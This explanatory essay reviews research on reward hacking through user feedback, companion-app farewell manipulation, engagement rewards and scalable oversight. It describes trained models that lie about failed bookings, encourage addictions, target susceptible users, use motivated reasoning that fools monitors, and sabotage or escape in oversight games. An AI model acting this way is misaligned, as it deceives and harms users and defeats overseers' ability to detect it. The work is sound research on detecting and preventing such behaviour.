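In the first experiments, every simulated user gave ratings that the model being trained could exploit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote roughly 128,000 opening situations, and the model being trained never saw the same one twice, so it had to learn general tactics.

In therapy conversations, users described a temptation such as gambling, theft or violence and rated the chatbot highly if it supported them. One user, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets, was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice.

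In booking assistance, the model tried to book a flight, hotel, table or event, and the booking system returned an error that the user could not see. Users gave low ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, even when the error message included an instruction not to provide false information. Sometimes it instead raised doubts about the trip or acted as if it had never tried to book.

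Some simulated users asked for advice because they were unsure whether to do something harmful. In one conversation, a transplant patient was thinking about skipping a dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection, and the trained model replied that one missed dose would hardly matter. The simulation then had the patient skip the dose, feel wonderful and rate the rest of the conversation highly. The model learned to leave out risks because users who took the harmful action gave higher ratings afterwards.

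On political questions, the model inferred the user's opinion and agreed with it, however extreme. It told a user who admired forceful leaders that violence was necessary and offered Stalin as a good example.

The table gives the average ratings before and after training, from the version of the paper that Williams and colleagues published in 2025.

| Setting | Turns | What the model learned | Rating before | Rating after |
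|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 1 | Encouraging harmful wishes | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| Booking assistance | 2 | Lying about failed bookings, or discouraging the booking | 2.9 | 8.3 |
| Action advice | 2 | Omitting risks | 8.4 | 9.5 |
| Political questions | 1 | Agreeing with extreme views | 6.8 | 9.6 |

Action advice is the only setting where the model gains by changing what the user does between turns. If each message were its own episode, the model would get no reward from the patient's later good mood after advising them to skip a dose. Shorter episodes would therefore remove part of the incentive to manipulate in action advice, but not in therapy talk or political questions, where each episode was already a single reply.

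Some of these behaviors carried over to new settings. A model trained only on action advice lied about bookings and earned an average of 7.7 in booking assistance, up from 2.9. The researchers also tried training on conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and the model was not significantly more harmful than after training on one or two. They attribute this to their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation over long conversations more effective.

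### Singling out 2% of users

Most people in therapy would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging their addiction, so Williams and colleagues included two kinds of users in the therapy conversations. Susceptible users, whom the paper calls "gameable", gave high ratings for such encouragement, while independent users preferred honest support. Before each conversation, the chatbot received notes about the user, which described susceptible users as trusting or dependent on the chatbot.

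When only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in them and to treat everyone else properly. The researchers gave one such model the same message from two versions of Mateo, a restaurant owner who had shouted at his sous-chef and snapped at his wife. Only the character traits in the notes differed. The model offered to help the independent Mateo find the causes of his anger, but it told the susceptible one that his staff should be more fearful and his wife more submissive.

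The ratings show why telling users apart is worth so much to the model. A model trained only on susceptible users earned 8.61 from them but 1.42 from independent users, while the original model earned 4.30 and 6.79. If q is the share of susceptible users, encouraging everyone beats the original behavior only when

8.61q + 1.42(1 − q) > 4.30q + 6.79(1 − q),

which requires q to be above about 55%. At 2%, a model that encouraged everyone would lose far more than it gained. The model that had learned to distinguish them earned 6.50 from susceptible users and 7.14 from independent ones, so it beat the original with both groups.

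The model can also learn to target susceptible users from a cue unrelated to gullibility. Williams and colleagues ran tests in which half the users were susceptible and the notes differed only in favorite color, which was red for susceptible users and blue for the others. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes described gullibility. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had made the safety-trained model more careful. In another test, conversations with both groups opened identically, so the model could learn about a user only from her reply. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

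In a talk on the experiments, *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll (2024) concluded that any memory or information about individual evaluators lets a model exploit their weaknesses. Paid annotators are partly protected because the model usually knows nothing about who will rate its answer, so it can use only tactics that work on annotators in general. But hiding users' personal details from the model would not help with failed bookings, because no user could see the error.

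### Why average tests missed it

When 2% of users are susceptible, the average rating across all users rises from about 6.74 to 7.13, and almost nine-tenths of that rise comes from independent users. A developer would see a modest and mostly genuine improvement. Reading conversations at random might not reveal the problem either, since a sample of 50 has about a 36% chance of including no susceptible users.

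Williams and colleagues tested the trained models on two of the sycophancy tests designed by Sharma and colleagues and on a standard test of toxic language. Higher scores are worse on all three.

| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users susceptible | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% susceptible | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
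| Therapy talk, with safety data added | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking assistance | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |

The model that targeted 2% of users scored slightly better than the original, and the one that lied about bookings scored the same. These tests contain no notes about a trusting user and no failed bookings, so they don't trigger the behavior the models had learned. Separately, a model trained with 10% susceptible users advised against methamphetamine when it had no notes about the user, but recommended the drug when the researchers added two lines describing a dependent user.

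An AI judge could recognize the harm in therapy talk and political questions when it read conversations like those used in training. But only the developer has those conversations, and the judge often missed the subtler manipulation in the other two settings.

### Safety data and filtering

The first remedy was to mix examples of safe behavior into every round of training. Williams and colleagues took these from two public datasets of human preferences about harmful and harmless replies. Even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce the harmful behavior, but they did lower the test scores (fourth row of the table). The model therefore looked safer than the original while still encouraging users' addictions, so adding safety data can make this kind of manipulation harder to find.

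The second remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. The researchers tried four versions of this filter:

- The judge received a general instruction to identify harmful behavior.
- It received a longer list of principles to apply.
- It rated harm from 1 to 5, and the researchers discarded anything above 2.
- The researchers used the rejected conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them.

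Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best, and combining the advantages of the last two versions did not produce a better filter. Carroll said that harm fell somewhat in therapy talk, by a fairly small amount in booking assistance, and not drastically elsewhere.

The filter failed in two ways. The first was in therapy talk and political questions, where it removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful by learning from the borderline ones that remained. After filtered training, for example, the model told a truck driver that smoking was a necessary tool for his job. If users keep giving a thumbs up to the more indulgent of two acceptable replies, the model can learn to be more indulgent than any reply it trained on.

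In booking assistance and action advice, the judge let many harmful conversations through, even though the researchers had shown it the booking errors and told it that hiding them from the user was deception. Filtering stopped the model from claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking. When one user wanted a pass for a film festival, the version trained without a filter invented ticket details. The version trained with a filter said that reading subtitles for several films can be tiring and suggested trying a short film first. A user will eventually discover that a booking doesn't exist, but she may never learn that the model discouraged her because the booking system was down.

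Carroll compared this to a game of whack-a-mole, because a detector removes one tactic while the ratings still reward others. An audience member asked whether a model could identify susceptible users so that developers could leave them out of training. Carroll thought this might be possible, since the relevant traits sometimes appeared in the trained model's reasoning. It would work only where a minority of users are susceptible, so again it would not help with the booking errors.

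### Distorted reasoning

Williams and colleagues asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before replying, which it had never done during training. The reasoning sometimes openly described using a person's dependence on the chatbot, but far more often it justified the harmful advice as good for the user. For example, when the user was a restaurant owner three days off methamphetamine, the model wrote that it had a duty as a therapist to help him feel worthy, and that the drug was the way to do it.

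To try to rule out any such excuse, the researchers then wrote notes saying that thousands of doctors were certain the drug would kill this user, who had never taken it and didn't want to. In most replies, the model concluded that the doctors were wrong. In one, it misread the notes and claimed he would die without the drug. Only one of 20 replies advised against taking it, and this was the only time the researchers saw written reasoning lead the model away from a harmful recommendation.

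They call this motivated reasoning and do not claim that it reveals how the model reaches its decisions. Their instructions also influenced the text by pressing the model to keep questioning its motives until it reached the root of them. The experiment therefore can't establish whether the model planned its manipulation or training had merely selected it. Motivated reasoning is the common case, and it is harder for monitors to catch because a search for admitted bad intentions would find only a therapist's explanation of how to help. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) followed this up on five tasks and found that motivated reasoning can emerge in ordinary reinforcement learning without any pressure on the reasoning itself, and that it can fool monitors that read it.

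### Artificial users and small models

The weakest part of the evidence is the feedback. Williams and colleagues instructed the simulated users to want approval for their bad habits, made the booking system fail every time, and arranged for harmful actions to turn out pleasantly. Under those conditions, manipulation earned the highest ratings. The experiments show that a safety-trained model quickly learns to manipulate users when this is rewarded, but they do not show how often real users would reward it.

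The researchers concede that parts of the setup are unrealistic and say they wanted to show that such behavior can emerge, not measure how common it is. Their main reply is the 2% result, in which a few users who reward harmful advice are enough to produce the behavior if the model can identify them. Real people do sometimes want validation, judge an answer before its consequences arrive, or fail to see what an assistant has done. This reply is good for therapy talk but weaker for action advice, where the model would have to predict which users will enjoy a harmful choice. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this depends on what information the model has about those users.

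The researchers did not test real users because repeated deployment would be expensive and, in settings like these, possibly unethical. They cited the human study by Wen and colleagues as support, but later criticism has cast doubt on its reading-comprehension results. None of that study's experiments involved emotional pressure or targeting of particular users.

Model size is less of a problem, because training also greatly increased harmful behavior in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, even though the researchers had tuned the method less carefully for them. All of these models are small by current standards. Stronger safety training might help a more capable model resist bad incentives, but such a model would also be better at working out what a particular user wants to hear.

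### Later work on user feedback

Some users may reward bad answers on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) showed that a small amount of malicious feedback from users with no special access can make a model spread false information to all its users. Williams and colleagues had listed such poisoning among the reasons to expect faulty ratings.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a trial with real users. The researchers trained a reward model to predict when a user would give a message a "Love" reaction, then compared a baseline model with two others that gave this prediction moderate or heavy weight. Each model received at least a million prompts. Love reactions rose with the weight, especially in role-playing, relationship support and companionship. The model with the heavy weight also began ending conversations unnecessarily. This is much milder than the behavior models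 learned from simulated users, but you can't tell from an average reaction rate whether a model treats a small group of users differently.

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, saw behavior much like that in the booking experiment while training its coding agent, Composer, on live use. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, and it could not be penalized for code it didn't write. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, just as the booking assistant had learned to question the trip. Cursor noticed that the share of requests leading to an edit was falling and changed the reward. The fall was visible in the overall editing rate. A change confined to 2% of users would be harder to notice there, because it could lower that rate by at most two percentage points.

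## Emotional pressure that raises ratings and engagement within a session

Users of companion apps such as Replika, Character.ai and Chai talk to a chatbot as they would to a friend or partner. *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (Harvard Gazette, 2025) reports that an earlier study by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School found that about half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with their AI companion. The apps make money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so they usually earn more when people stay longer. A developer could therefore score a session by its length rather than the user's rating. A myopic agent can pursue either score because both arrive within the episode, but they reward different kinds of emotional pressure.

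### Ratings and session length

Suppose a man tells his companion chatbot after twenty minutes that he has to go to bed. If it wishes him good night, he leaves and gives the session four stars. If it replies that it is always alone when he goes, he spends ten minutes reassuring it and then gives three stars because he is annoyed. An agent that maximizes session length will make the guilt appeal, while one that maximizes the rating will say good night. Ignoring his goodbye would have much the same effect as the guilt appeal, keeping him there without pleasing him.

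Affection and praise can raise both ratings and engagement. In OpenAI's own trials, users liked the flattering GPT-4o update that the company later withdrew. Scientific American quotes a user of the companion app Replika who received the message "I miss you. Can I send you a selfie?" two minutes after downloading it. This is one person's account, and it doesn't show whether training produced the message or a developer wrote it.

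### How companion apps answer a goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what apps do when a user says goodbye, because the user clearly wants to leave then. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all by searching conversations for 60 farewell phrases. They found at least one in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 11.5% of those on Flourish, a wellness app. People who had exchanged more messages were more likely to say goodbye.

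The researchers then tested six apps. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, then the researchers sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app, using new accounts or fresh conversations so that earlier conversations didn't carry over. Two of the researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics and analyzed only the replies on which they agreed.

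PolyBuzz gave manipulative replies to 59% of farewells, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.ai to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%. These five average 37.4%, which is the study's best-known figure. It leaves out Flourish, which gave none. The most common tactic, in 34% of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. The others were:

- claiming that the chatbot would be hurt or needed the user (21%);
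- pressing the user to answer a question (20%);
- hinting at something the user would miss (16%);
- describing physical restraint, such as grabbing the user's arm (13%);
- carrying on as if the user had not said goodbye (3%).

This part of the study only observed behavior. De Freitas and colleagues think the apps' aims matter, since Flourish was designed for well-being. But they leave open whether the replies came from optimizing the models, from developers' instructions or from side effects of fine-tuning. On Character.ai, users create the characters, so a possessive reply might follow a description that a user wrote.

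### What people did next

The researchers measured the effect of these tactics by writing them into their own chatbot. In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a GPT-4 companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Jessie answered with either a polite goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

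In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read a farewell and a reply from an imaginary app. They rated on 100-point scales how inclined they would be to stop using the app and to criticize it to others. The table combines the averages from both experiments.

| Reply to the farewell | Extra time | Extra messages | Intention to quit | Intention to criticize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral or polite goodbye | 16 s | 0.23 | 46 | 35 |
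| Has one more thing to say | 98 s | 3.60 | 43 | 36 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 s | 1.59 | 74 | 67 |
| Demands an answer | 55 s | 1.46 | 60 | 52 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 s | 0.98 | 48 | 39 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 s | 0.93 | 70 | 62 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than a polite goodbye did. The paper's headline figure, a 14-fold increase in messages, comes from the reply about having one more thing to say, which works through fear of missing out. The baseline was very low, because at least three-quarters of the people who received a polite goodbye wrote nothing more. In absolute terms, the reply kept people about 80 seconds longer.

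Participants then rated how much curiosity, anger, guilt and enjoyment they had felt. Curiosity statistically accounted for part of the effect of "one more thing". Anger accounted for some of the extra messages and words after each of the five replies, but not for the extra time, as one would expect if people sent a quick retort and left. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of the replies, because people reported their feelings only after chatting.

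The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. Participants repeated that they wanted to leave in 75% of them and replied politely in 43%. When Jessie claimed to exist only for one participant, they replied, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Everyone in the "one more thing" group showed curiosity.

In an earlier example, a woman stayed with her chatbot out of guilt and then gave the evening five stars. These experiments neither support that story nor rule it out. De Freitas and colleagues point out that guilt usually requires an established relationship, and participants had known Jessie for 15 minutes. Curiosity depends much less on a relationship. In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, "one more thing" worked as well after a 5-minute conversation as after a 15-minute one. It raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 points, while enjoyment stayed at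 about 57.

### Costs after the session

The experiments did not collect star ratings for the session, but users' intention to criticize the app is a reasonable substitute. By that measure, an agent that maximizes ratings would avoid grabbing the user's arm or saying that it needs them, while an agent that maximizes session length would prefer either to a polite goodbye. Saying "one more thing" kept people longest and caused no measurable resentment, so an agent trained on almost any mixture of ratings and session length would learn to use it.

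In Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, De Freitas says that people are not very good at detecting this tactic. But participants in his own research rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, which suggests that they noticed something, although they didn't hold it against the app.

An agent that maximizes only the current session has no reason to care whether the user comes back. Suppose a session normally has 30 messages before the farewell, and let r be the chance that the user returns for another session. If m is the number of messages in each session, the expected total over all sessions is

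m / (1 − r).

Using the experiment's averages, m is about 30.2 when the chatbot says a polite goodbye and 30.9 when it says it needs the user. Suppose this pleading lowers r from 90% to 85%. The expected total then falls from 302 messages to 206. A company that wanted the most messages in the long run would stop the pleading, but an agent with γ = 0 would continue because it considers only the current session, where 30.9 is more than 30.2.

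The return rates are invented, and intending to quit an imaginary app is not the same as quitting a real one. The example also shows that a longer horizon would not remove every tactic. "One more thing" raises m to 33.6 with no measured effect on the intention to quit, so an agent maximizing the total would keep using it. Such an agent could also gain by making the user dependent on it, which is the kind of long-term plan that myopic training is meant to prevent.

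Users may be harmed in ways that neither score measures. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users over time and linked sustained companionship with the chatbot to lower well-being, partly through less contact with other people. But the study did not assign anyone to use the app, so other differences between users may explain the link. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day randomized trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with a companion or played word games. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and a follow-up four weeks later found that the word games were more habit-forming. A chatbot can therefore prolong a session without being especially addictive.

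### Engagement as a training reward

Chai's researchers had described using engagement as a reward two years before the farewell study. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, argue that engagement and entertainment are what developers of social chatbots should optimize. Their system worked in three steps:

1. They labelled past replies by what the user did next. A reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least K more messages, where K was usually 1 or 2.
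2. They trained a small reward model to predict these labels.
3. For each new message, the chatbot drafted four replies and the app sent the one that the reward model scored highest.

Irvine and colleagues' chatbot was GPT-J, an open model they had fine-tuned on novels. They did not train it on engagement, so all the pressure toward engagement came from choosing among its drafts. They planned to use the reward model to train the chatbot later.

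This labelling penalizes a chatbot for ending a conversation well. When a user says he is going to bed, a reply wishing him good night counts as not engaging if he then leaves. If the chatbot instead says it has one more thing to tell him and he asks what it is, the reply counts as engaging when K is 1.

Irvine and colleagues also tested labels based on the app's retry button, which users press to get a different reply from the chatbot. They compared three reward models against using none over thirty days.

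| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Predicting whether the user would keep talking produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in returning users. An agent that maximizes the length of the current session can therefore fail to serve even the company's interest in users coming back.

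Chai's users gave the maximum of four stars to 84% of the replies they rated. Selecting replies likely to get four stars lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, which is within the margin of error, while selecting replies likely to get at least three stars lengthened them by 9.8%. Users rated single replies, so their ratings are only a rough guide to how people would rate a whole session.

The paper measures how long people talked and whether they returned, but not what the selected replies contained. Those replies may have been needier, or they may just have contained better stories. In the later farewell study, Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative replies among the five apps that used them. This is some evidence against a simple link between engagement rewards and manipulative goodbyes, although Chai may have changed its system between the two studies.

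### Tests for manipulative design

A dark pattern is an interface design that steers people against their own intentions. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests language models for dark patterns with 660 prompts in six categories. One category, user retention, covers attempts to create a sense of friendship with the user, especially by misrepresenting what a chatbot is. Fourteen models each answered every prompt once, and three AI models judged the replies.

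On average, the models showed the user-retention pattern in 77% of replies, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. Sycophancy appeared in only 13%, so a model that is rarely sycophantic can still present itself as the user's friend. These models are now old, and Kran and colleagues wrote the prompts to provoke the behavior, so the rates are not estimates of how often it occurs in ordinary use.

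Like the audit of farewells, DarkBench measures behavior without identifying its cause. Kran and colleagues write that some models are "explicitly designed" to favor their developers' products, but replies alone can't show what anyone intended. They also tested the models without the private instructions that companies add to their products, and those instructions may strengthen or suppress these patterns. Because each test is a single reply, DarkBench can't measure what happens when a user tries to end a long conversation. To measure that, developers would need something closer to the farewell audit, with simulated users who have talked to the chatbot for weeks.

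### Warmth and accuracy

A developer can make a chatbot affectionate without rewarding it for anyone's approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. They had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in a warmer style without changing the content, then fine-tuned five models to imitate the rewritten replies.

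The researchers then asked the models questions about medicine, general facts, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. Warmth training raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 when the user stated a wrong belief. The warm models still did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and maths, apart from the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A developer who relied on those tests would probably miss the problem. Asking for warmth in a model's instructions had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

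To test whether fine-tuning itself raised error rates, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Their error rates rose by at most 3 percentage points, and some fell by as much as 13.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this explanation in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They fine-tuned three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same source and included a version with the original replies unchanged. For Llama 3.1 8B, the unchanged and warm replies each lowered the score on a test of common falsehoods from 74% to 65%. On maths, the unchanged replies lowered the score from 39% to 25%, while the warm ones slightly raised it. Shi and colleagues conclude that the mismatch between the training conversations and the tests caused most of the decline.

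Both results could be right. Shi and colleagues used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and about ten times as many conversations, while the cold-style comparison covered only larger models. Fine-tuning on old chat logs may harm small models regardless of tone, and warmth may do additional harm in larger ones. Training the larger models on unchanged replies would test this.

The two teams also disagree about how users' emotions affect models. Shi and colleagues found that adding sadness, anger, happiness or desperation to a question made models more honest on one test but usually worsened their medical reasoning. Base Llama's medical score fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes directed people to crisis support instead of answering.

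Shi and colleagues also tried using a firm tone for users' mistaken opinions and a warm one for emotional support. This raised the share of non-sycophantic answers from Llama 3.1 8B from 3.7% to only 9.6%. In a preliminary experiment, they used reinforcement learning to reward a small Qwen model mainly for empathy. It became more empathetic but less honest and worse at recalling facts. This is their closest test of what happens when an agent is scored on how caring it seems, but it was a single training run on one model.

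### Laws on emotional manipulation

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned manipulative techniques that impair people's ability to make a free and informed choice, but only when the manipulation causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Keeping somebody in a chat for another 80 seconds would probably not meet that condition by itself.

US state legislators introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, of which 16 became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026). Karpas reports that most chatbot bills of the past two years require disclosure and do not restrict manipulative design. For example, California's SB 243, enacted in 2025, requires companion apps to tell users that they are talking to an AI if they might think otherwise (Mondaq, *State Companion Bot Laws*). For minors, it also requires regular reminders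 of this and suggestions to take a break (Rogers, 2026). Michal Luria, who studies chatbots at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Karpas that almost all users know they are talking to an AI, and that knowing it doesn't change how they respond. The farewell experiments support Luria's view, since the participants knew that Jessie was an AI and many of them still apologized or made polite excuses.

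Washington State Legislature's *ESSB 5984* requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent chatbots from simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a user wants to leave, and from using excessive praise to prolong use. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly would ban similar displays of distress unless an adult user had chosen them. These clauses cover a chatbot that says it needs the user, which kept people in the experiment for 42 seconds, but not one that says it has one more thing to tell them, which kept them for 98 seconds.

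## How the capability gap between agent and evaluator changes the payoff

The capability gap is how far the agent exceeds its evaluator in knowledge and skill on the matter she is judging. Most people misled in the experiments so far could have caught the agent with more time or a fuller view of its work, but extra time helps less as the gap widens. A tenant with a free afternoon can look up a statute, but she may be unable to judge a legal argument she lacks the training to follow.

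### A simple model

In the earlier example of the tenant's deposit, where an honest answer earns 0.6, a missed flaw 0.8 and a caught one 0, deception pays when she catches fewer than 25% of flaws. Suppose her chance of catching one depends on the capability gap g:

p = 1 / (1 + e^g).

When the evaluator and the agent are evenly matched, g is 0 and she catches half the flaws. Her chance of catching a flaw falls to 25% when e^g = 3, so deception starts to benefit the agent at a g of about 1.1. Real detection may not follow this illustrative curve, which has the same shape as the Elo formula for predicting chess results from players' ratings. A g of 1.1 corresponds to a lead of about 190 Elo points.

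A more capable agent may also be more persuasive, which would raise the score a flawed answer gets when the evaluator misses the flaw. The last two columns show the flawed answer's average score, compared with 0.60 for an honest answer.

| Gap g | Chance she catches the flaw | Missed flaw earns 0.8 | Missed flaw earns 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.70 | 0.79 |
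| 3 | 5% | 0.76 | 0.86 |

If a missed flaw earns u, a caught one c and an honest answer h, deception starts to pay at

g = ln[(h − c) / (u − h)].

Raising u from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers this threshold from 1.1 to 0.69, where she still catches a third of all flaws.

Capability can also favor honesty. If a better agent's honest answers earn 0.75 and an answer with a missed flaw still earns 0.8, the threshold rises to 2.7. If persuasive skill adds 0.1 to both kinds of answer, the threshold rises slightly, to 1.25. A growing gap makes flaws harder to detect, but its effect on the payoff also depends on whether the agent's skill helps flawed answers more than honest ones.

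### Knowing what the agent knows

Christiano calls the detection problem informed oversight. To penalize harm, the evaluator has to know whatever the agent knows about it. Arbital's *Informed oversight* states the condition formally. The evaluator's score must be an efficient estimate of the action's true value from the agent's point of view, meaning that the agent can't predict her error. If the agent knows something relevant that she doesn't, it can predict her error and choose actions she will overrate.

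The evaluator can fail this condition even if she is smarter than the agent, because the agent may reach its answer through thoughts she never has. Suppose it solves a Sudoku that has many solutions and shows her only a few squares. She can find solutions of her own, but most won't match those squares, so she can't tell whether they belong to any solution. The agent can resolve this by showing her the rest of the grid. But if it gives her a picture of a cat that may contain a hidden message, it has no short proof that the message isn't there, so she has to give every picture the same score.

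The same thing can happen when more is at stake. Suppose an agent guards a computer network and earns a high score whenever the owner sees no sign of an attack. It can earn that score by disabling whatever would reveal an attack. The owner could watch every bit that crosses the network and still not notice, because she doesn't know what the bits do.

One critic asked why the overseer can't give a low rating to any action she doesn't understand. This would limit the agent to her own level, but she could raise that level later with help from AI. A defender of Christiano's approach replied that the agent could then never take actions that work well for reasons that are very hard to discover. AI help might not solve this, because by the time she understood today's action, a more capable agent would have found better ones that work for even more obscure reasons. Christiano illustrates the same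 choice with an AI that proposes a particle accelerator and defends the design with physics nobody can follow. People can approve it and see what happens, or refuse and permanently give up much of what the AI could do for them.

The critic then suggested that she could approve an action because it had worked before, without knowing why. The defender answered that the agent might know why it had only seemed to work. He also doubted that anyone could apply the original rule, since every action has some consequences she understands and others she doesn't.

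The critic then considered rating each action as if she had thought of it herself. But while a person who works out a sophisticated plan usually understands why it works, an agent that has searched for a highly rated plan may have found one whose only merit is its high rating.

The evaluator doesn't need to fully understand how the agent works. Linear regression, which fits a simple formula to data, finds better formulas than people could find by hand, but it probably doesn't capture anything about the data that its user doesn't already know. A large model is different because it learns from far more examples than the evaluator could study. Even with the same examples, she might not learn the same things.

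### Explanations and larger penalties

The critic also proposed that the agent explain each action. An agent seeking approval will explain what is good about its action, but in a case like the cat picture, the evaluator needs to hear what is wrong with it. Engineers could reward the agent for informative explanations as well as for the evaluator's rating. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, notes that the two rewards conflict whenever a good explanation would lower the rating. A commenter on Arbital adds that an agent rewarded for information would start to choose actions because there is a lot to reveal about them.

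Another remedy is to make the penalty large enough to compensate for how rarely the evaluator catches the agent. In Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, an agent writes an essay using a library too large for its evaluator to search. She compares the essay with a few random books, and if she finds plagiarism, she sets a penalty inversely proportional to her chance of finding it. Copying then has a negative expected score no matter how small that chance is.

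In the tenant example, when g is 5, the tenant has a 0.7% chance of catching a flaw and would need a penalty of about −29 for honesty to earn the agent a higher expected reward. Even that penalty could fail if she sometimes penalizes honest answers by mistake. Saunders identifies other problems with such penalties. The evaluator has to estimate her chance of detection, and an agent trying to avoid accidental copying may write about an obscure blog post instead of Shakespeare. If the agent does copy, it has an incentive to do so in the way she is least likely to detect.

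### When checking is easier than producing

An evaluator may not need the agent's skill to check its work. Anyone can check a completed Sudoku in a minute or two, however long it took to solve. In such cases, the relevant gap is between the agent's skill at hiding flaws and the evaluator's skill at finding them. That gap can be small even if the agent is far more capable overall.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) compared these skills in four games between AI models. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a secret killer from what the players say. In Debate, a judge chooses between two debaters. In Backdoor Code, an inspector looks for sabotage in a program, and in Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company. The researchers rated each model in both roles and compared the ratings with its general ability, measured by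 users' votes on Chatbot Arena.

| Game | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success of oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Both sides improve, villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judges improve, debaters stay level | 51.7% (guessing gives 50%) |
| Backdoor Code | Saboteurs improve much faster than inspectors | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Monitors improve, escaping AIs stay about level | 9.4% |

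The estimates come from lines fitted to the results and allow for a chain of intermediate overseers where that helps. On the simple curve, a 400-point lead corresponds to a g of 2.3 and a 9% chance of detection. Three of the estimates are close to 9%, although a lead in general ability doesn't produce an equal lead in skill at a game.

The games themselves give less support to the curve, because more capable agents did not always hide their flaws better. More capable models won more often at Backdoor Code because more of their sabotage worked, but their working backdoors were no harder to spot. In Wargames, the escaping AI's general ability made little difference. But Engels and colleagues only told the models to deceive, and an agent trained on its successes might learn to do it better.

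### A second agent to expose flaws

In a debate, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a less capable judge picks one. The judge may not know what is wrong with an answer, but the opposing debater might, and has a reason to point it out. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer that may be right or wrong and the judge can question it. Consultancy more closely resembles an agent seeking approval for its own work.

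Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested both a single adviser and a pair of debating advisers on questions about science-fiction stories that the advisers could read and the judges could not.

| Judge's accuracy | Question alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |

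The researchers then made the advisers more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. This made AI judges less accurate in consultancy and more accurate in debate. Consultants' persuasiveness increased more when they defended wrong answers, while the reverse was true for debaters. In terms of the simple model, greater persuasiveness moved the threshold toward deception when the adviser worked alone and toward honesty when it had an opponent.

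This result depended on a tool that verified quotations from the story. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without it, a debater could have invented a different story in which the wrong answer was right. Their judges' only disadvantage was that they could not read the story, whereas a future evaluator may be unable to follow the argument.

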